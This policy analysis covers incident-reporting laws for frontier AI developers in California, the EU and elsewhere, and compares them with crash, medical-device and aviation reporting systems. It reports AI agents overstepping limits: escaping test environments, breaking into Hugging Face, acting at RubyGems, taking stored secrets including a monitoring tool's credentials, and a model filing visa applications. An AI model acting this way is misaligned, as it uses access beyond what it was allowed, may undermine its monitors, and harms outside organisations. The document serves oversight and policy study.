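California's SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but it sets penalties only for large developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million. A well-funded start-up that has trained a very large model but sold little therefore faces no fine under the law if it fails to report. This gap is odd because a young company is less likely to have staff who watch for incidents.

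The 24-hour rule applies only when a "critical safety incident" has occurred and the developer finds that it could soon kill or seriously injure someone. Apart from the clause on deception, the definition of such an incident includes only events in which harm has already happened. The rule therefore mostly covers cases where further harm could soon follow, and it may not cover an agent that endangers people but has not yet hurt anyone.

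California exempts the reports from its public records law because the legislature found that they might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General may share them with the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government. From January 2027, the Office will publish a yearly report with anonymised totals. Because there are so few frontier developers, it may have to remove most of the detail to keep them anonymous.

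Large developers also send the Office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries could include near misses that the incident definition leaves out, but the law does not require developers to include them.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 shorten the deadline to 72 hours. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups them with California's law because all three combine transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A developer covered by all three will probably work to the 72-hour deadline everywhere, since it would be awkward to report an incident to New York within three days and to California only after fifteen. But New York and Illinois largely copied California's definition of an incident, so their officials will hear about the same few events, only sooner.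 A shorter deadline would not have changed California's decision that the Hugging Face break-in did not qualify.

### Federal bills and other countries

The United States has no general federal duty to report dangerous behaviour by an AI model. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) reviews older rules that might apply. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people whose personal data they have exposed, and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that conceals known dangers in its products.

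These rules depend on what happened to investors, customers or data, rather than on what the model did. If an agent breaks out of a test environment and the company stops it before it reaches anyone else's systems, none of these rules clearly applies.

Congress is considering several proposals. One bill, which its sponsor called a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill", would require companies to report AI behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would make some events reportable before they cause harm. Senators are also considering a duty of care, which would require companies to show that they had taken reasonable steps to prevent harm and allow the Secretary of Commerce to ask for the evidence. This would give companies a reason to look for problems, but would not by itself require them to report particular incidents to the government.

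SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate federal reporting rules that are at least as strict as the state's, and a developer can then comply with those instead. If the developer breaks the federal rules, it also violates SB 53. The federal rules need not require reports to California, so the state could end up enforcing a duty to report without receiving the reports.

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a provider that finds illegal content to stop producing it, correct the model and report to the authorities. This duty is broad, but it applies more to the content a model generates than to the actions an agent takes. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires companies whose systems exceed a computing threshold to set up a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and to submit the results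 of their safety measures to the science ministry. This is closer to a duty to prepare for incidents than to report each one.

### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is the best test so far of Article 55, because the company reported only one of three incidents to the AI Office. It reported the Hugging Face break-in, which the victim had made public. It did not report what its agents had done at RubyGems, the public software library, or that its agents had turned a German-language website into an improvised message board. Euractiv inferred that the company might be interpreting "serious incident" rather narrowly.

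The public learned of the RubyGems activity only in September, from independent security researchers who said that OpenAI's agents had, among other things, tried to exploit a recently discovered vulnerability. OpenAI said that its agents had used the library for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the attempts.

If OpenAI's account is correct, there was probably nothing to report. Even if the researchers' account is correct, a company could argue that an attempt to exploit a vulnerability is not yet a "serious cybersecurity breach", the Code's phrase. OpenAI's decision is therefore defensible on the wording, but harder to defend if the purpose of the law is early warning. If OpenAI noticed the activity at the time, a short report would have allowed the AI Office to examine the disputed facts. Instead, the question reached the regulator after outsiders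 had raised it, about four months after the event.

The Commission had warned developers earlier in September to take incident reporting seriously. In the week after the RubyGems disclosure, OpenAI published further cases of its models taking unexpected actions and announced an internal process for reporting such cases faster. That suggests public pressure had some effect, although the pressure depended on researchers who happened to be looking.

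The AI Office has also started requesting information from providers. It gained its powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. These went to providers in general, and included extra questions on Article 55 for those whose models carry systemic risk. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

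The requests about the incidents themselves became public in October. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Claude model had gained access to three outside organisations during tests, had already handed over documents voluntarily. Euronews reported that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays that account and adds that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers testing, because of its exemption for research.

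In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk's summary, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, among other questions. Some of those incidents may not have been serious enough to require a report, but the reporting duty is not giving the Commission much early warning if it has to ask how many there were.

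Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic (described in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The investigations could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson would say only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The case reportedly rests on the claim that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research. A decision on that ground would clarify how carefully companies must contain their models, but might not settle when they must report an escape. The dispute over what counts as a serious incident could therefore continue after the first enforcement case.

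### When the company decides

Before a company reports an event to a regulator, it has to notice the event, recognise that it might be reportable and conclude that it meets the reporting threshold. It can fail at any of these steps without meaning to conceal anything.

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident illustrates this. Constantin (2026) gives the dates in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. In late May an internal team noticed that models under test were reaching the open internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised another alert, and the on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue. In July the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

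When the staff on call were deciding whether to stop a test, no reporting law clearly required them to consider telling a regulator, because the agents had not yet done any harm that met the legal definitions. If California had required companies to report an escape from a test environment within its usual limit of 15 days, the report would have been due by about the middle of June, a month before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. Somebody outside the team running the test would then have had to read about the problem and could have asked why the test was still going, although an official might also have done nothing with the report.

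Under SB 53, a slow analysis can postpone the reporting deadline. The 15 days begin when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, and an event involving deception counts as one only if it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Until the developer has finished analysing the event, it can reasonably say that it has discovered no such incident. Article 73 of the EU AI Act is better because it also sets an outer limit that runs from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, even if the provider has not established the cause.

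Companies also cannot report what they have not detected. Inside OpenAI's systems, the agents obtained 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the June alert. An agent with such credentials might be able to interfere with the tool meant to detect it. OpenAI's technical report states that the safeguards in the company's public products would have identified the incident as unsafe, but OpenAI was not relying on them in the environment where it tested its strongest models.

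The laws deal with detection only indirectly. Article 55 requires providers to "keep track of" relevant information, and signatories of the Code promise to set up processes and resources for doing so. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they identify critical safety incidents. A developer that does not follow its framework can face the same $1 million penalty as for failing to report. This is useful because the Attorney General could penalise a company for not looking for incidents. But companies write their own frameworks, and could make their commitments vague enough to meet easily.

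Regulators have few ways to tell whether a company has left something out. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that SB 53 contains no systematic check on compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. Outside checks are harder still because the reports are confidential. In the RubyGems case, a journalist asked the Commission whether OpenAI had filed a report, and a spokesperson answered. Californians can ask too, but they have no right to see the reports.

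*Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, defends the law's basic design. Frontier companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law relies on them to manage risks and disclose their evidence, while government bodies verify what they say. But the report lists getting enough information on serious incidents to the government among the tasks still ahead. Uuk reports that three civil society groups make a similar point about the EU's AI Act in an open letter. They say that the most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

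Companies have a financial reason to read the thresholds narrowly. A report can lead to questions, an investigation and bad publicity, which a company avoids by staying silent unless somebody finds out. The size of the penalty therefore matters. For a company with $20 billion in yearly sales, the European maximum of 3% is $600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million, or 0.005% of sales. If that company expected to lose more than $1 million in business by reporting, it would save money under California's law by staying silent, even if it were certain to be fined.

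Companies have reasons besides fines to report incidents. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, customers may leave a company that has concealed an incident, and many employees would object to the concealment. A company may also prefer to tell its regulator about an event before a newspaper does. These pressures are strongest when a victim or an outside researcher is likely to reveal the event anyway. A mandatory report would add most when the only evidence is in the company's own logs, because the pressures are weakest then.

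### Burden, duplication and vagueness

Companies and their lawyers object that the duties are burdensome. The people who best understand an incident are usually trying to contain it, and reporting within 72 hours or five days takes them away from that work. act legal expects the European duty to require significant effort, including new processes and cultural change, but thinks this work will also help companies detect risks earlier.

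The laws already make some allowance for the burden of reporting. Under the Code, the first report needs to include only what the provider knows, and the detail can match the severity of the incident. California requires little more than a date and a short description, and SB 53 applies only to frontier developers, few of which are small businesses. The burden is a stronger objection to the long follow-up than to a brief first notice. Eight documents over six months may be reasonable for a break-in at a hospital, but they seem excessive for an incident that turns out to be minor.

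Duplication is a more serious problem. If an agent escaped its developer's control and shut down equipment in hospitals in California and France, and patients died, the developer would have to report to the AI Office, within two days if the shutdown counted as a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It would also have to report to California within 15 days, or within 24 hours if more patients were in danger. From 2027, it would probably have to report to New York and Illinois within 72 hours as well. It might also have to notify investors and the people whose data the agent had exposed.

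Each law reduces overlapping reporting duties only within its own territory. Under the EU AI Act, providers of AI in medical devices, and of many high-risk systems that already have equivalent reporting duties, need to report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73. SB 53 overrides new local rules in California and lets federal rules replace its own. But neither California nor Brussels has a way to accept a report written for the other. Officials could avoid much of the duplication by accepting the same first notice, with each jurisdiction adding its own questions later. Abolishing the duty in one jurisdiction would save less work, since the company would still have to report to the others.

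The third objection is that the rules are vague, and the companies have a good case. DLA Piper (2025) notes that many terms in the EU's definition of a serious incident are undefined or vague, which has drawn broad criticism from industry. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* makes the same complaint about the Code of Practice, which leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents open and may conflict with companies' existing processes. But the firm also notes that these gaps give providers some leeway. Vague terms force cautious companies to pay for legal advice and may lead them to over-report. They also let less cautious companies decide that an awkward event was not serious. OpenAI's silence on RubyGems shows why regulators should want clearer terms as much as companies do.

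Some developers have asked for more regulation. In August 2026, OpenAI called for California's framework to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). This weakens the claim that the industry as a whole finds the present duties too heavy. However, the disagreement is about which additional events to report, and OpenAI's call does not show which ones it would be willing to report.

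Waiting for a perfect definition can also delay reporting. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed federal framework for frontier AI, compared the phrase "critical safety incident" with a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed that law, the incidents that companies must report still had no settled definition. California avoided such a delay by writing its definition into the statute, but that definition did not cover the Hugging Face break-in. LawAI's proposals would reduce both risks, because companies could start reporting at once from a list of observable events, which the Office of Emergency Services could extend by regulation.

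## What compulsory reports on vehicles and medical devices show

US companies have had to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021. Manufacturers of medical devices have had to report injuries for decades, and some of these devices now contain AI. Both systems cover far more events than the laws for frontier developers do. The crash rules also leave companies much less room to decide that an event does not count.

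### The Standing General Order on crashes

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, issued its Standing General Order in 2021. The order applies to companies it names. As of May 2026 there were 106, including carmakers, developers of driving software and operators of driverless fleets. It covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system, such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, can do all the driving in at least some conditions. "Level 2" driver assistance, such as Ford's BlueCruise, steers and controls speed, but a human driver has to keep watching the road.

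The current version is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025. A company has five days to report a crash if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end, and if the crash

- killed somebody or sent somebody to hospital
- involved hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other "vulnerable road user"
- set off an air bag
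- led to a vehicle being towed away (for automated driving systems only).

Reports of less serious crashes involving automated driving systems, such as those causing more than $1,000 of property damage, are due by the 15th of the following month.

These rules don't require the company to decide whether its software caused the crash. If another driver rear-ends a robotaxi at a red light and an air bag goes off, the operator has to report it. The five days begin when the company receives "notice", which can come from a lawsuit, a customer's complaint or a newspaper article, and the company must report even if it has not verified the facts. A carmaker can hardly dispute whether an air bag went off, whereas OpenAI could argue that what its agents did at RubyGems was not a serious incident.

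The maximum fine is $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. Filing a single report 30 days late could therefore cost a company about $836,000.

Until 2025, companies had only one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains why the agency now allows five. Companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while NHTSA often did not follow up for several days. Most companies also contacted the agency directly after a particularly noteworthy crash. Very short deadlines for AI companies may likewise achieve little unless someone at the agency is ready to act on the reports. However, OpenAI's silence on RubyGems suggests that AI regulators cannot count on companies to contact them informally, which was part of the reason NHTSA could relax its deadline.

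The 2025 amendment also ended most duplicate reports and the monthly filings in which companies confirmed they had nothing to report. Companies no longer have to report driver-assistance crashes that were reportable only because a vehicle was towed. A fall in reports after June 2025 may therefore reflect the new rules rather than safer cars.

Based on the reports it has received, NHTSA expects about 9,574 a year: 5,425 first reports on automated driving systems, 3,704 on driver assistance (which the agency calls a high-end estimate) and 445 updates. It expects three quarters of all reports to take about 15 minutes each to review. That comes to roughly 1,800 hours, or about one employee's working year, though the remaining quarter will take longer. These figures suggest that an agency can handle thousands of reports if they are short and follow a standard form, which partly addresses the worry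 that broad AI reporting rules would produce too many reports to read.

### Avride's 16 crashes

In May 2026, crash reports led NHTSA to investigate Avride, a company that runs some of its automated cars on Uber's ride-hailing platform. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026), which opened the investigation, cites 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin among a fleet of about 200 vehicles. A human operator was in the driver's seat in each crash, and the only alleged injury was minor. In videos of the crashes, NHTSA's staff saw Avride's cars change lanes into vehicles beside them, fail to slow down for stopped vehicles and hit stationary objects.

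Any one of these crashes might have looked like bad luck or a slow reaction by the operator, but together they suggested a fault in the software. NHTSA could see this only because the order requires reports of minor crashes too. If the order had covered only deaths and serious injuries, as many AI laws do, the agency would probably have received none of the 16 reports.

Avride recalled 223 vehicles in August. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), which contains Avride's own account, the company had released software updates between 5 January and 26 March that resolved the lane-change fault. All the cars had them by 27 April, nine days before the investigation opened, so the investigation did not cause the main repair. But it made Avride re-examine the crashes together, along with records of near misses and system disengagements, and Avride then concluded that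 the fault had warranted a recall. The public now has a description of a defect that the company might otherwise have fixed without telling anyone.

NHTSA sometimes opens an investigation before reports show a pattern. In January 2026 it opened one after a single report, which its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) cites.

### Waymo and the school buses

The order covers only crashes, so it does not capture one of the more worrying problems with automated cars, which is driving past stopped school buses. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta with nobody at the wheel drove around a stopped school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, passing close to children who were getting off. Waymo did not have to report this because the car hit nothing.

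NHTSA learned of the event from the media and opened an investigation in October (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had probably already happened. The Austin school district had documented 19 by late November, according to an email from an NHTSA official to Waymo (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025).

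Waymo filed a recall in December for a software update that it had finished installing on 17 November. But most of the incidents NHTSA identified in its investigation happened after that date. In November 2026 the agency opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

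Requiring companies to report near misses would have helped here, though perhaps only a little. If the software did not detect that it had to stop for the bus, it may not have logged the event as unusual. People beside the road could see the mistake immediately, much as users often report wrong answers that a chatbot's monitors miss.

### Why the counts cannot rank manufacturers

*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) describes further deaths in crashes where federal filings listed a Tesla driving system as engaged. NHTSA warns that the overall number of reports is "not a meaningful safety metric", so such numbers are a poor basis for comparing manufacturers.

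The most obvious gap is that companies do not have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles drive. A large fleet with a good record can therefore produce more reports than a small fleet with a bad one. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, had recommended that manufacturers report the miles driven with these systems on. In March 2026 the NTSB (2026) closed that recommendation, classifying NHTSA's response as "unacceptable action". IIHS, a safety institute funded by insurers, also wants standardised mileage reporting.

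Manufacturers also differ in how many of their crashes they hear about. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* notes that some manufacturers receive detailed data from their cars almost immediately after a crash, while others may depend on a complaint from the owner. In one of two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise in early 2024, a Ford in San Antonio hit a stationary car and killed the other driver. The Ford was part of one of the company's data-collection programmes, which recorded its last sample six seconds before the impact. Yet Ford learned of the crash two weeks later from a social media post, according to Consumer Reports' comments to NHTSA on the order (2026).

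In Philadelphia, two people died when a Ford ran into a stopped car. The Ford started an automatic emergency call about two seconds after the crash, but the data it sent did not include the status of BlueCruise, its driver-assistance system. The company learned of the crash a month later, when NTSB investigators contacted it, and then filed the report that the order requires. It had designed its data programmes to evaluate BlueCruise, not to transmit crash data.

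A manufacturer that is good at detecting crashes looks worse in the statistics than one that detects few and so has little to report. Consumer Reports proposes requiring any company that has the technical ability to monitor its cars to identify and report incidents. The NTSB would go further and require new cars with Level 2 systems to notify the manufacturer of reportable crashes. The NTSB's proposal seems better, because under Consumer Reports' rule a manufacturer could avoid the duty by never building the connection needed to monitor its cars. NHTSA has kept the order as it is for now, saying that most of the proposed changes went beyond a renewal.

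One crash can produce several reports. Companies file an updated version when they learn something new, and two companies may report the same crash if they have different information. NHTSA's list of reports on Avride has 18 entries for 16 crashes, because one report appears in three versions. Avride refers to 21 incidents in its account of the same investigation.

A made-up example shows how much these differences can matter.

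| | Manufacturer A | Manufacturer B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports filed | 240 | 60 |
| Crashes, after removing repeat reports | 200 | 60 |
| Share of its crashes that the manufacturer hears about | 100% | 40% |
| Actual crashes | 200 | 150 |
| Miles driven with the system on | 400 million | 100 million |
| Crashes per million miles | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Manufacturer A files four times as many reports as B, but its crash rate is a third of B's. In the real data, nobody outside the companies can fill in the rows for mileage and unnoticed crashes. Even the last row would not show which system is safer if A's customers mostly used it on motorways and B's mostly in cities.

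Outsiders also lack some facts about individual crashes, because companies can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation system, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Without the version, nobody outside NHTSA can check whether crashes stopped after an update. Consumer Reports argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely be secret.

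The data still serve NHTSA's stated purpose of finding crashes and trends that deserve a closer look. Sixteen similar crashes in a fleet of 200 cars were worth investigating whether or not Avride had a higher crash rate than its competitors.

### Reports on AI in medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports on medical devices in a public database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must generally report within 30 days of learning that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that would be likely to do so if it happened again, so the rule covers some near misses, unlike NHTSA's order. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries, while doctors and patients may report voluntarily.

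In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Babic, Cohen and colleagues matched AI-enabled devices that the FDA had cleared with reports in MAUDE. They found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, nearly all about a handful of products. Products draw more reports when they are widely used or when their errors are easy to notice, so these counts don't show which products are dangerous and which are safe. A patient can see that a blood-sugar meter's reading is absurd, but a radiologist may never find out that the software missed a tumour.

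The reports also often leave out facts that readers need. For *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), Handley, Krevat and colleagues read 429 reports on AI-enabled devices. They judged that AI might have contributed to the event in 108 (25%) and that another 148 (34%) contained too little information to tell. Reports about AI-enabled devices therefore often don't concern AI, so counting them all overstates the number of known AI failures.

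In an earlier study, *More than algorithms* (2023), Lyell, Wang and colleagues classified 266 reports filed between 2015 and October 2021. Problems with the data going into the device, such as a poor image, contributed to 82% of the events. Mistakes in how people used the devices accounted for only 7%, but were about four times as likely to cause harm. An investigator who examined only the model would miss both kinds of problem.

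Wrong predictions may be rare in these reports partly because the reporting system is better suited to broken hardware. FDA rules define a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. A pump that stops clearly fits that definition. But software that looks for strokes on brain scans with a stated sensitivity of 90% should find only 90 of every 100 strokes. If it misses one and the patient is harmed, it may still have performed exactly as specified, leaving the hospital with no obvious malfunction to report.

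A gradual loss of accuracy is even harder to report. Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner, and the software's sensitivity falls to 80% on the new images. If the hospital sees 200 strokes a year, the software now misses 40 instead of 20. That is a serious defect, but none of the 40 misses looks different from the 20 expected ones. People can detect the defect only by comparing this year's results with last year's, but a device report normally describes a single event.

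Bias raises the same difficulty. If the software finds 92% of strokes in men and 80% in women, no individual woman's scan shows the gap. Babic and colleagues conclude that the present system is poorly suited to problems such as a change in the patients or in the relation between symptoms and disease. Hospitals would need to report results regularly for whole groups of patients, as well as individual events. This would be expensive, because someone has to establish which patients really had a stroke.

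### What carries over to general-purpose AI

The most useful idea to borrow from the crash order is a trigger that anybody can check, such as an air bag going off. For AI agents, the trigger might be that an agent reached a computer outside its test environment or used a password nobody had given it. LawAI's proposed list of observable events works this way, so a company would not have to judge how dangerous an event was before reporting it.

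Ford's late discoveries have a clear parallel in AI companies that do not monitor their internal tests. But Ford could fit its cars with a system that reports crashes, while the provider of a consumer chatbot has no similar way to detect whether a user followed the chatbot's advice and fell ill, even though it usually has the whole conversation.

AI companies should also report how much people use their systems, but conversations are a worse measure of use than miles driven. If a chatbot causes one serious injury per million conversations, and all the injuries come from the 1% of conversations about medicine, the rate for medical conversations is one in 10,000, a hundred times the overall rate. A provider would have to break down its usage by subject for the rate to be very useful, and it would misclassify some conversations.

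The FDA can compare a medical device's performance with a specification for its intended use. A general-purpose chatbot may help with a tax return, a love letter and a question about chest pain, so it has no single intended use, and no specification states how often it may be wrong about each task. The FDA's imperfect test for a malfunction is therefore hard to apply to chatbots, and a rule for reporting their harms has to rely more on what happened to people.

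The crash order's 30-second window does not transfer to chatbots either. It works because a driving system usually contributes to a crash within seconds, and few people crash by coincidence just after switching it on. A chatbot may influence somebody over months. If a rule required a report whenever a user died within a week of using a chatbot, one with 500 million weekly users would generate about 48,000 reports a week, assuming a death rate of 0.5% a year, and nearly all of those deaths would be unrelated to the chatbot. The rule would also need to require a connection in content, such as a conversation about the drug that the person later took. The only evidence of that connection may be a chat history on a locked phone, whereas a car crash leaves a damaged vehicle and often a police report.

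## Getting companies, employees and researchers to report voluntarily

Mandatory rules miss events that nobody thought to list, such as a driverless car passing a stopped school bus. Voluntary reporting can cover anything that worries a pilot, an engineer or a researcher, but only if they don't expect reporting to harm them. Most proposals for AI copy the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), through which pilots and other aviation workers tell NASA about unsafe situations and their own mistakes.

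### How NASA collects pilots' mistakes

In December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood their instructions for the approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had run into similar trouble that October, but United shared the lesson only within the company, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme in May 1975 and soon asked NASA to receive the reports. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* quotes the agency's explanation that its own "regulatory and enforcement roles would discourage the aviation community from trusting" the programme. Unlike the FAA, NASA cannot fine pilots or suspend their certificates.

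Suppose a pilot descends below the assigned altitude by mistake. The pilot fills in a form online or on paper, with a name and address on a strip at the top. Two analysts, both experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen the report within five working days. If it describes a hazard, they can send a warning without the pilot's name to whoever can fix it. They combine reports about the same event and choose some for full analysis, and they may telephone the pilot with questions. NASA returns the strip to the pilot as proof of filing, removes every identifying detail from the record and destroys the original report. Only the anonymous record enters the public database.

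ASRS reports are confidential rather than anonymous. NASA briefly knows who wrote each one, so its analysts can ask about missing facts. In 2012 the programme's director said it had never violated a reporter's confidentiality in a million reports over 36 years (NBAA 2012).

Reporters also get two kinds of legal protection. Federal rules bar the FAA from using a report to NASA as evidence against the person who filed it, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, for example from radar, it may still record a violation, but it imposes no fine or suspension if

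- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of qualification or competence
- the FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years
- the person sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

A pilot who deliberately flies too low gets no waiver. Pilots can file any number of reports, but because the FAA can still record a violation, they can in effect use the waiver only about once every five years.

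NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023, or 408 per working day, compared with about 400 a month when the system began. AOPA, a pilots' association, more recently put the figure at about 100,000 a year. By the end of 2023, NASA had issued 7,436 alerts from about 2.07 million reports, or one for every 278. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots might misread in bad weather. NASA cannot order such changes, so it depends on airports, airlines and the FAA to act on what it tells them.

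### What is different about AI companies

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) protects individuals from one regulator, which is valuable to pilots because they need a certificate to work. AI engineers don't need a certificate and are more likely to fear dismissal, which a promise from a government agency cannot prevent. Companies that report have other worries, including regulators, lawsuits, rivals and the press.

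Removing names also protects AI companies much less than it protects pilots. An American pilot who reports a wrong turn on a taxiway is one of many thousands who could have made it. But if six frontier developers each filed 20 reports a year, a reader would have only 120 reports to match to six companies. A report of agents that escaped from a test of hacking skills and broke into a platform for sharing AI models would identify OpenAI however carefully somebody edited it. An agency could remove more detail or wait longer before publishing, but other developers need the detail soon to check their own systems.

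Competition also discourages AI companies from reporting. An account of a failed test can reveal what a company is training and how it measures progress, and a competitor could use the report to win customers. Airlines compete too, but they have stronger reasons to share safety reports because they fly similar aircraft through the same airports, and a crash at one airline frightens the passengers of all of them.

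Reports could also become evidence in court. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed and when engineers knew is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as it is to people trying to prevent the next incident. Lawyers who expect this will advise companies to write as little as possible. NASA reduces the problem by destroying the original report, but investigators of an AI incident may need the technical record for months.

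One solution is to protect the report but not the facts in it. The 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks keeps a company's report, and documents written solely to prepare it, out of evidence, but courts can still use the company's ordinary records. Under a similar rule for AI, if an agent deleted a hospital's files, the hospital could still sue and demand the agent's logs, but it could not use the developer's report to the agency as evidence. This seems a better model than broad immunity, which would leave victims to bear the losses from a failure because the developer had reported it.

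### Why a company might stay silent even if reporting is safe

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers share safety-critical information with government, other developers and civil society. Developers would gain as a group, because each could correct a fault before suffering from it. But this creates a free-rider problem, because the company that reports bears the burden while most of the benefit goes to others.

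Suppose five developers use similar software to confine their agents during tests, and one of them discovers a hole in it. Telling the other four would save each of them $3 million, or $12 million in all, but cost the discoverer $5 million in legal advice, bad publicity and lost advantage. The group would be $7 million better off, but the discoverer would gain nothing because it already knows about the hole. A safe harbour, meaning a rule that protects a reporter from some legal consequences, might reduce the discoverer's cost to $1 million, but it would still lose money by reporting.

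Giving the warnings only to companies that contribute their own would help more. If each of the five makes one such discovery a year, a company that withholds its own saves $5 million but loses $12 million worth of warnings from the other four. But the others cannot easily tell whether a company that shares nothing is hiding a discovery or has made none, and a company could keep receiving warnings by sharing only trivial findings.

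The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced in March 2025 that its member companies, which then included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities of frontier models. A private forum can act quickly and lets engineers discuss details that they would not publish. But the Forum concentrates on severe risks, so it probably does not cover harms such as a chatbot's flattery, and outsiders cannot check what its members tell one another. A hospital or police force would also not learn through a sharing agreement between companies that an AI agent had been in its systems.

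### The White House's demand and the federal channel

In October 2026 the US government pressured AI companies to report incidents. On 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had filed visa applications on the department's website, and the next day it published a report on several such episodes. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, responded by demanding that all AI companies disclose and remedy such incidents. It called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but named no penalty or means of enforcement (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, citing Axios).

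The task force's leaders also warned companies against "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". However, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first formal meeting, on 15 October. Reporting therefore stayed legally voluntary unless some other law required it, although a company that wants the government's goodwill has a reason to heed the warning. The warning may also have discouraged companies from reporting, because it followed a disclosure that Anthropic had made itself.

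The task force assigned Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to build a system through which AI companies would warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). On 16 October, the standards agency NIST and two security agencies, NSA and CISA, published their voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents break their operators' limits. According to Hoefer, the practices create channels for reporting incidents and near misses to the three agencies. They also ask developers to reconstruct what the agents did, look for the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting a system.

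None of the three agencies regulates AI companies, so formally they resemble NASA. NIST looks like the best fit, since it mainly does research and sets standards. However, the three agencies are less separate from people who can punish companies than NASA is in aviation. One of the task force's four leaders chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can take companies to court over unsafe products. Officials at the Commerce Department's AI standards centre, which is supposed to be independent, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Commerce is also NIST's parent department, so a company could reasonably wonder who else would read a report it sent to NIST.

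On 12 November the task force advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months or longer to encourage companies to report. An official said the old thresholds for acting against companies over cybersecurity incidents might be outdated and might discourage them from sharing information, according to *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), published by the Chinese financial site 金融界. The site also reports that the FTC had hinted at legal action against AI companies only weeks earlier.

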